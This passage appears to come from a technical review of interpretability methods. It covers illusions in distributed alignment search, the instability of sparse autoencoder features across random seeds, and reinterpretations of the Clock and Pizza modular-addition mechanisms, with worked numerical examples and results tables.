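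Wu and colleagues also object that plots of how the activations vary cannot show which directions are active, because activations can separate two groups of prompts without having any causal role. But Makelov and colleagues intervened by removing the disconnected part, so they did not rely on the plots alone.

### When an abnormal activation does harm

Any patch that moves a dormant direction puts the network in an abnormal state. In 2025, Grant and colleagues asked instead when such a state undermines a conclusion. They call the state harmless if the difference doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that ordinary inputs never use. The patch in the example with d and m has both effects, because it moves the activations by 2 along a direction that later computation doesn't use and by 2 along one that changes the answer.

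One example shows that the same intervention can affect two inputs for different reasons. A small network with three ReLU neurons sorts four-number activations into classes A and B, choosing A if any neuron is active. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To change the classification from B to A, a researcher subtracts the class B average from the class A average and adds the result, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations.

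| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First B, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both B activations now count as A. The first does so through neuron 3, which is inactive in every natural activation, and the second through neuron 1, which is also active in one of the natural A activations. A success rate of 100% would not show this difference.

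An intervention can also do damage that the experiment does not detect. In an extended version of this network, the changed activation produces the expected answer in one context but a third, unrelated answer in another. Ruling this out would require testing every context.

Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is enough to show that a direction can control the model, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Grant and colleagues therefore offer no general test for harm. Instead, they added a penalty to DAS training that keeps patched activations close to the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the departure without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions trained with the penalty alone also worked better on classes left out of training.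 They caution that a smaller departure makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally restricts its search to directions, or to linear changes of coordinates. Liu and Chen summarise a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues as showing that, without this restriction, a sufficiently flexible map between activations and variables can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues add that the result depends on several assumptions, including a powerful non-linear map.

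The underlying problem is that a flexible map can do the computation itself. If a network's activations are different for every input, a map that can rearrange them in any way could compute the algorithm's variable from them and store it in a coordinate of its own. When a researcher swaps that coordinate, the reverse map can produce an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The test then succeeds whether or not the network ever computed the variable, so two contradictory algorithms could both receive perfect scores.

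Linear maps have much less freedom, which is a good reason to prefer them, but a linear search still produced the illusory direction in MLP layer 8. Sutter and colleagues also observed that a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's accuracy on the task, and suggested that the map may be learning the task too.

### Checks against known answers

By 2025 it was clear that hidden pathways could mislead researchers, but no one could say how well a proposed check detects them, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an ordinary model. Liu and Chen's benchmark of September 2026 addresses this by using models with known, planted pathways. The model must choose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" in one task, and "is" or "are" after "The keys near the cabinet" in the other. A planted unit becomes active only if activity in a later MLP layer exceeds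 the highest level that any benchmark prompt produces. For every intervention on a model with planted units, the researchers could switch those units off and see whether the answer changed back.

They then scored several checks on successful interventions. Each check's score is the probability that it ranks a success through a planted route as more suspicious than a genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the different models, tasks and kinds of planted route.

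| Check | Some unit leaves its normal range | Every unit stays in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the patched activation from natural ones | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of adding the abnormal part to natural runs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Holding later neurons within their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

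Measuring how unusual the patched activation looks is close to useless, and on the pronoun task it was worse than guessing for every model. The copying network suggests why. Its natural activations all lie on the line (x, 0, x). Patching h₃, the accepted patch, gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from that line, while patching along the halfway direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.45 from it. The accepted patch is more unusual, but the network doesn't read the part of the activation that is abnormal.

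The better checks rerun the patched network while holding each later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. They work well when a route drives individual neurons beyond their usual range, although Liu and Chen designed those routes so that such a check could detect them. The right-hand column shows the harder test, where results are poor for some models and acceptable for others. None of the checks was reliable on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

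#### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

The benchmark also tested how heavily DAS relies on hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the more visible types, 81–100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their effect through those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 17–76% in the three larger models. These results do not measure how common such pathways are in real models, but they show that DAS will use one if it is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism, as Makelov and colleagues feared.

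On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut the share of DAS's successes that depended mainly on planted routes from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the natural signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted routes.

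Results from unaltered models partly supported each side of the earlier dispute. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using its own best direction and the direction in which activations vary most. It still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of the 2,232 successes relied on neurons outside their normal range. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that a genuine signal can spread over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 such successes on the "is" or "are" task relied on neurons outside their normal range. These may be natural examples of the illusion, but nobody can confirm this without a planted answer.

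The absence of a warning is weak evidence. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted routes, it flagged 80–94% of the successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of the rest.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Patching the direction in MLP layer 8 had a larger effect than patching the whole layer, which was part of the evidence against that direction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turned this comparison into a general method. Copying the whole state at a location involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone and can serve as a reference for the effect of anything DAS learns there.

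Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and let w be the gradient of the output, which describes how the output responds to small changes. For small changes, patching along a direction v of length one has the effect

(w·v)(v·Δ)

The effects of a full set of directions at right angles to each other add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together push the output the opposite way. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole state has an effect of 1, the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. The illusion is the extreme case, in which w and Δ are at right angles. With Δ = (4, 0) and w = (0, 1), the whole state has no effect, while the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 2 and the direction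 at right angles to it has an effect of −2. These are the cancelling directions from the earlier example.

In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS usually had a larger effect than copying the whole state, and the difference was significant at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in the residual stream. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the same layer. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

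The cause is largely the training objective. DAS is usually trained to make the predicted answer as probable as possible, which favors ever larger effects. In the last state before the output, where copying the whole state is equivalent to replacing the input, DAS typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of replacing the input, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the objective, training DAS to match that effect, the result was typically within 3% of it. Elsewhere in the network, directions trained to match the effect of copying the whole state also came close to it. A higher DAS score is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a better explanation.

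The comparison has limits as a test for illusions. In the copying network, the halfway direction and the whole state both give an output of 5, so the illusory direction passes. In GPT-2 small, the comparison flags the direction in MLP layer 8 (46.7% against −8%), but it also flags the residual-stream direction that both teams accept (140.7% against 123.6%). More specific evidence separates those two directions. The accepted one keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part, known heads write to it, and known heads read from it. The checks against known heads are possible only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of the circuit, and researchers who use DAS to explore an unfamiliar task don't have that knowledge.

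## Sparse autoencoders that learn different features from different seeds, 2025–2026

Researchers showed in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn mostly different features. They often use sparse autoencoders when they have no known circuit to check against, since the method needs no hypothesis about what the network computes. They label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and many had hoped that the features were the network's real units.

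The autoencoders are trained from different seeds, but the network under study stays the same. Unlike the Clock and the Pizza, their dictionaries are therefore rival descriptions of the same activations, and both may reconstruct them equally well.

### How researchers match features

For an activation h, the autoencoder computes the coefficient of feature i as fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ), where eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector and cᵢ is a constant. The usual training objective, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) set out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, is to minimise

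‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and the second term pushes most coefficients to zero. The dictionary vectors have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the coefficients. Researchers call this version a ReLU autoencoder. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each activation.

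The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires first matching their features. The simplest method matches each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other with the highest cosine similarity, but several features can then share one match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose one dictionary contains features A and B, and the other contains X and Y. A has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with X and 0.20 with Y, while B has 0.85 with X and 0.30 with Y. The simple method matches both A and B to X. The Hungarian algorithm matches A to X and B to Y, for a total of 1.20, which shows that B has no good match of its own.

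Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the one-to-one assignment twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the dictionary vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both assignments, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

### What changed with the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42%. Training for longer raised the overlap, while adding features or increasing k lowered it.

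Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some features would remain unmatched no matter how many more autoencoders were trained.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then measured how accurately a model could use it to judge whether the feature was active in a given text. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder was active on characters inside longer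 words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A researcher who trained only the other autoencoder would have had no sign that the first feature was missing.

These results seemed to contradict earlier ones. Braun and colleagues had found that ReLU autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small learned similar features from different seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that 94% of features had a counterpart in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Both teams used the simple method and looked only at the dictionary vectors, but Paulo and Belrose found that this choice made little difference in their own data. They considered autoencoder type and dictionary size more likely explanations, noting that both earlier teams used ReLU. Size is a weak explanation for Braun and colleagues'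 result, because their dictionary started with 46,080 features and about 26,000 remained active after training.

Braun and colleagues also described an exception, in which they trained autoencoders only to preserve the network's final output, not to reconstruct its activations accurately. Different seeds then gave quite different features. The reconstructed activations led to nearly the same output through different activations in the later layers. When training also required the later layers' activations to match the originals, the features agreed across seeds again.

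### ReLU or TopK

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several types of autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a dictionary vector whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did.

| Type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
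|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU dictionaries were the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, was as accurate as the last TopK dictionary and had fewer unstable features. Among the TopK dictionaries, every increase in k improved accuracy and reduced stability.

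Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M, with TopK ahead of ReLU. They measured the average absolute cosine over all one-to-one pairs and chose the training settings that maximised it for each type. TopK scored about 0.80. The ReLU dictionaries contained more features that were hardly ever active, which lowered their average and may explain part of the reversal.

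If 70% of matched pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38, the average would be 0.80, so an average of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features are shared. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. A language model rated how similar the explanations of matched features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs with cosines below about 0.11 averaged 1.71.

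### Two perfect dictionaries for one plane

Two dictionaries can contain different features and both reconstruct the same activations exactly. For example, suppose the activations lie in a plane. One dictionary has three unit vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly with at most two positive coefficients, because the point lies between two neighbouring vectors or along one of them. The table shows this for points at distance 1 from the centre.

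| Direction of the point | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 × (0°) | 1 × (60°) + 1 × (300°) |
| 60° | 1 × (0°) + 1 × (120°) | 1 × (60°) |
| 90° | 0.58 × (0°) + 1.15 × (120°) | 1.15 × (60°) + 0.58 × (180°) |

Each vector in the first dictionary is 60° from two vectors in the second (cosine 0.5) and directly opposite the third (cosine −1). No pair passes a threshold of 0.7, so by that test the dictionaries share no features, even though both are perfect. Song and colleagues' measure ignores the sign of the cosine, so it would pair each vector with its opposite and give the maximum score of 1. That score is misleading here because coefficients are never negative, so a feature cannot stand in for its opposite.

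Any other rotation also gives a perfect dictionary. At a threshold of 0.7, vectors up to 45.6° apart count as the same, so if the rotation were random, the two dictionaries would fully match 76% of the time in a plane. Such chance matches are very unlikely in hundreds of dimensions.

The distribution of the data can determine which dictionary training favours. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, both dictionaries have the same average sparsity penalty, and only the random starting weights favour one over the other. If most points lie near 0°, 120° and 240°, the penalty is about 1 per point for the first dictionary and about 2 for the second, so training should favour the first from almost any seed.

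#### When the features must be unique

A sparse description with at most m active features is unique if the dictionary's spark is greater than 2m, a mathematical result explained in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025). The spark is the size of the smallest set of the dictionary's vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Any three vectors in the plane are dependent, so the spark of three or more such vectors is at most 3. The result therefore does not guarantee uniqueness for two active features, which would require a spark above 4.

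This condition makes the coefficients unique once the dictionary is known. Song and colleagues also use a theorem under which the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its vectors. They argue that TopK training pushes towards the theorem's requirements, which include exact sparsity, perfect reconstruction and data that cover enough combinations of features. The theorem's set of examples is far too large to collect. Its size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary, which has more than 360 digits for 16,384 features with 64 active. Smaller sets might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not explain why TopK dictionaries agree as well as they do on real activations.

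An ordinary autoencoder also could not compute the coefficients in the plane example exactly. The coefficient of the 0° vector follows one linear formula above the horizontal axis and a different one below it, but a ReLU or TopK encoder has only one formula per feature. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues more generally that the usual encoder is probably too simple to find the solutions that the uniqueness theorems cover.

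Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as the data grow, but only if all the best solutions share one set of features. That condition fails for points spread evenly in a plane, and more data does not change this. In their experiments, good reconstruction was also a poor guide to whether autoencoders had learned the same features. On Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their features strictly matched its features. The share was 29% for autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens.

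### Unstable features in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to find out what the unstable features were. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Explanations of unstable features were also more likely to contain the word "substring" (38.9%, compared with 11.3% for stable features) and less likely to contain "phrase" (4.1%, compared with 32.0%).

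The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to roughly offset the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers inserted those activations into the network. Most of what the autoencoder captures is therefore in features that nearly every run finds.

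The unstable features also had structure rather than pointing in random directions. Together they occupied a smaller region of the activation space than the stable ones, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The main directions of this region in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different seeds produce different vectors within one shared subspace, as the two dictionaries do in the plane example.

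The researchers tested the idea on artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features they learned in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run and matched the known features poorly. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2. A region with more than half the dimensions of the whole space is also a much looser constraint than a plane.

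Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected isolated features to be the most stable, because every run would have to find them, while crowded ones would leave room for rotation. The result fits less well with the account that unstable features are mainly ones packed into a small subspace, since crowded features would then be more likely to be the less stable ones.

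Because a crowded region offers more chances of a false match, Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. When the researchers randomly rotated the second dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, no pair reached 0.7.

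The number of active features, k, mattered even more. In Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and only 3.4% with k = 256. Many features in the k = 256 dictionary were almost never active, but only about 16% of the active ones were stable. The spark condition may be relevant, because Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions. Any 513 vectors are therefore linearly dependent, and the condition cannot hold for any k above 256.

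### Ablating a feature and its match

Two features with a high cosine similarity point in similar directions, but they may be active on different inputs, and removing them may change the network in different ways. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using ReLU autoencoders on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

Li removed one feature's contribution from a layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its output, δ. Li then did the same for the matching feature from another seed, which gave a change δ′. The pair's error is

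‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

with both parts summed over many images. An error of 0 means that the two ablations have identical effects, and a match that did nothing would have an error of 1. Li counted a pair as passing if its error was at most 0.25. Each row of the table covers 2,560 pairs.

| Layer tested | Features active at once | Both cosines above 0.7 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
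| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with high cosines failed, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2 layer 6. The controls show that pairs are unlikely to pass by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per layer passed when the second autoencoder had random dictionary vectors, and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

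Part of the gap comes from how strict the two standards are. Li also calculated the same error at the edited layer, before the rest of the model runs, where it equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the two dictionary vectors, ρ is the cosine of the two features' coefficients across all tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's coefficients relative to the first's. Even with perfectly matched activity (ρ = 1) and the most favourable r, a pair with c = 0.7 has an error of 0.51. For the error to fall to 0.25, c must be at least 0.87. Many pairs that pass the usual threshold therefore differ substantially in what they contribute.

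This error at the edited layer predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. It can't completely replace the full test, because later computation can magnify a small difference. One pair repeatedly passed at the layer and failed at the output, even on new images.

Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted sum of several features from the other dictionary. The sum passed only slightly more often than the single match, and almost never when that match was poor. Two dictionaries can still cover the same subspace even if no fixed combination of features in one reproduces a feature in the other, as in the plane example. For a point at 60°, the first dictionary's 0° feature contributes a vector along 0°. The second dictionary has only its 60° feature active, and no weight can turn that into a vector along 0°.

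### Making the dictionaries agree

Changes to training can make autoencoders from different seeds learn more of the same features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, the proportion of active features shared by autoencoders from two seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

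However, about 90% of the features stopped working during training. At k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features remained active. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the rise in the percentage shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary autoencoder of that size for comparison.

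They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's vector to the activations to change the text the model writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it, counting only features for which a language model could produce a valid explanation. All 300 sampled features met that condition without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it.

The starting point of under 2% is also far below the 64% of features that Lim and colleagues found stable in the same layer of the same model. They used smaller dictionaries and compared only the dictionary vectors, but even when only those vectors are compared, fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised features had a match above 0.7. A percentage of shared features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the autoencoders were trained and how their features were matched.

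Gerasimov and colleagues raised agreement between runs without shrinking the dictionary. They pooled the features from several runs, merged near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Some of its features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. Because the method requires training several autoencoders, it does not show that a single run could achieve the same result.

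### Whether agreement makes a feature real

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement across seeds. If features change from run to run, researchers can't reproduce circuits built from them and must label the features again each time. Some researchers reply that a useful decomposition doesn't need to be unique. Barez and colleagues take a middle position, recommending that researchers report stability across seeds and treat a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. They also recommend ablating each feature to check that it has the effect its label implies.

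Autoencoders trained from different seeds can disagree even when the underlying features are real. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, the data came from 80 known features and the autoencoders had room for 160. Each dictionary matched the known features closely, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. With so much spare capacity, several learned vectors could closely match one true feature, and different runs learned different ones. Different runs also rarely agreed on the 20 features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in a plane, although those features were real by construction.

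When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared. The explanations of the remaining features could still score well, so agreement across seeds revealed a difference that the interpretability scores did not. This is good evidence that stable features depend on something GPT-2 learned, but weaker evidence that they are the units GPT-2 computes with.

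Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Comparing seeds tests only uniqueness. Their own dictionaries did well on that test, with 94% of features matched, but were neither complete nor atomic.

To test whether a small GPT-2 dictionary was complete, the researchers added features to it from a larger one. Features with no close counterpart in the small dictionary generally reduced its error, so it had been missing information. To test whether features could be broken down further, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 vectors of a large dictionary. It described each vector as a combination of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These combinations accounted for only 55%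 of the variance in the vectors.

The sparsity penalty can make runs with different seeds agree on a feature that the network does not have. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. If the dictionary is large enough, training therefore favours the nine combinations whatever the seed, and every run would learn a "blue square" feature. Li's ablation test would not expose the mistake, because removing that feature would have the same effect in every run.

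Testing on inputs missing from the training data could distinguish these two dictionaries. If the training data contained no blue triangles, the six-feature dictionary could still reconstruct one from its blue and triangle features. The other dictionary would have features for only the remaining eight combinations, and because its coefficients cannot be negative, no mixture of them gives a blue triangle without adding an unwanted colour or shape.

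## Clock and Pizza reread as one mechanism, 2024–2025

Unlike researchers who use sparse autoencoders, those who study modular addition largely agree on a network's units, which are sines and cosines at a few frequencies. They disagree about how the network combines them. Between December 2024 and December 2025, three papers reexamined the Clock and the Pizza. One explained a step of the Pizza that had remained unclear, and the other two argued that both kinds of network use the same algorithm.

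### How the Pizza network doubles an angle

The Pizza algorithm relies on the MLP layer to double the angle of the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues checked this by listing the layer's outputs for every input, which shows that the layer doubles the angle but not how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* by training 151 one-layer transformers with constant attention to add modulo 59.

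Each of the 512 neurons in such a network responds mainly to one frequency. Its preactivation (its input before the ReLU) is approximately proportional to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

where φ is the neuron's phase, an angle that determines which midpoints activate it most. The neuron then changes the logit of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, and in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the trained weights followed this rule almost exactly.

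Doubling the phase makes the two opposite slices of the pizza agree. Midpoints on opposite sides of the centre activate neurons whose phases differ by 180°. The output phases of those neurons differ by 360°, a full turn, so both groups favour the same answer. If the phases are evenly spread, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over a full turn, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle of the area under the curve:

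∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron on the circle, so it comes out of the sum as an absolute value, which gives the Pizza formula.

Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on this approximation's error from the weights alone, without running the layer on every input. For the main network's four frequencies, the limit was 48–70% of the integral's average size, where 100% would be no better than assuming the integral is zero. The actual errors were only 3–5%, so the approximation is much more accurate than the proof can guarantee. The explanation fit some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, but only 54 of those 100 had roughly evenly spaced phases.

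### A Pizza network with Clock-like logits

Yip and colleagues fitted the two 2023 formulas to the main network's logits. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%. But this network has constant attention, so its attention layer cannot multiply the two inputs as the Clock requires.

They traced the discrepancy to a fainter wave, at twice the main frequency, in most neurons. Because ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2, they could examine the two terms separately. With only the |x|/2 term, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%. The x/2 term carries the fainter wave to the logits, where it adds a correction proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

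The correction helps the right answer most when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, which is where the Pizza fails. The table shows its effect on the correct logit, assuming the correction is 0.37 times the size of the Pizza term.

| Angle between a and b | Pizza term | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.37 | 0.63 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

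With a correction of this size, the Clock formula would explain about 98.5% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 86%, close to the measured figures. The network still adds its inputs and doubles the angle, but its outputs look like a Clock's.

This supports Zhong and colleagues' conjecture that the faint partner circles in Model A, their constant-attention network, formed to compensate for the Pizza's weakness. It also explains why the Pizza formula fitted Model A's circles so well when each was isolated, which removed its partner.

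However, this result weakens an argument that the network studied by Nanda and colleagues uses the Clock. The argument was that the Clock formula fitted the network's logits too well for a pure Pizza. The formula can fit a Pizza with corrections just as well, so the fit no longer rules out a network that adds its inputs.

### Neurons as sums of two waves

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, extended this description to networks with ordinary attention and networks with none. They call a neuron simple if its preactivation is a wave in a plus a wave in b, each with its own phase:

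cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The neuron's effect on the logit of c is proportional to cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). The neurons that Yip and colleagues described are the special case in which φ₁ = φ₂.

Nanda and colleagues had fitted neurons with a formula that allowed products of waves as well as sums. McCracken and colleagues found that the first layer rarely needs the products. To test this, they trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, using ten seeds for each, and replaced the first-layer preactivations with fitted sums of two waves. For most combinations, every network still answered every question correctly. In transformers with more than one layer, neurons after the first layer often needed waves in a + b as well.

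The substitution is good evidence that these networks can work without products in the first layer. It is weaker evidence that the products have no effect, because a network's circles correct one another's errors, so accuracy can stay at 100% even if one circle gets worse.

Simple neurons can also produce the Clock's logits without multiplication in the attention layer. If a network has many neurons at one frequency, whose phases φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently over a full turn, summing over all the phases removes the dependence on a − b and leaves a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The ReLU supplies the non-linearity. Clock-like logits therefore do not show that a network multiplies sines and cosines as the Clock does.

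McCracken and colleagues also proposed an answer to the question, left open in 2023, of why many networks had embeddings that did not look circular. In a network trained to add modulo 91, they plotted pairs of principal components against each other. Two components with the same frequency traced a circle, while components with different frequencies traced more complicated curves. Some of the embeddings that looked non-circular may therefore contain ordinary circles that researchers missed because they paired the wrong components.

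### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose for all these networks is modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, the theorem says that the remainders after dividing by each of them identify a single answer. For example, 91 = 7 × 13. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, a calculator could work with remainders:

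- Modulo 7, the inputs are 1 and 2, so the answer leaves remainder 3. It must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on.
- Modulo 13, the inputs are 11 and 12, so the answer leaves remainder 10. It must be one of 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.

The only number from 0 to 90 in both lists is 10, which is the answer. Each list is a coset, like the classes of permutations in the coset account.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. On a circle of frequency k, neighbouring points differ by a fixed step d, where dk leaves remainder 1 after division by 59. An approximate coset contains the numbers within a few steps of a given number. The three main circles in Model A have steps of 4 (frequency 44, counting backwards), 7 (frequency 17) and 20 (frequency 3). For the sum 40 + 30, which makes 11, the closest candidates on these circles are:

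- 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 in steps of 4
- 56, 4, 11, 18 and 25 in steps of 7
- 30, 50, 11, 31 and 51 in steps of 20

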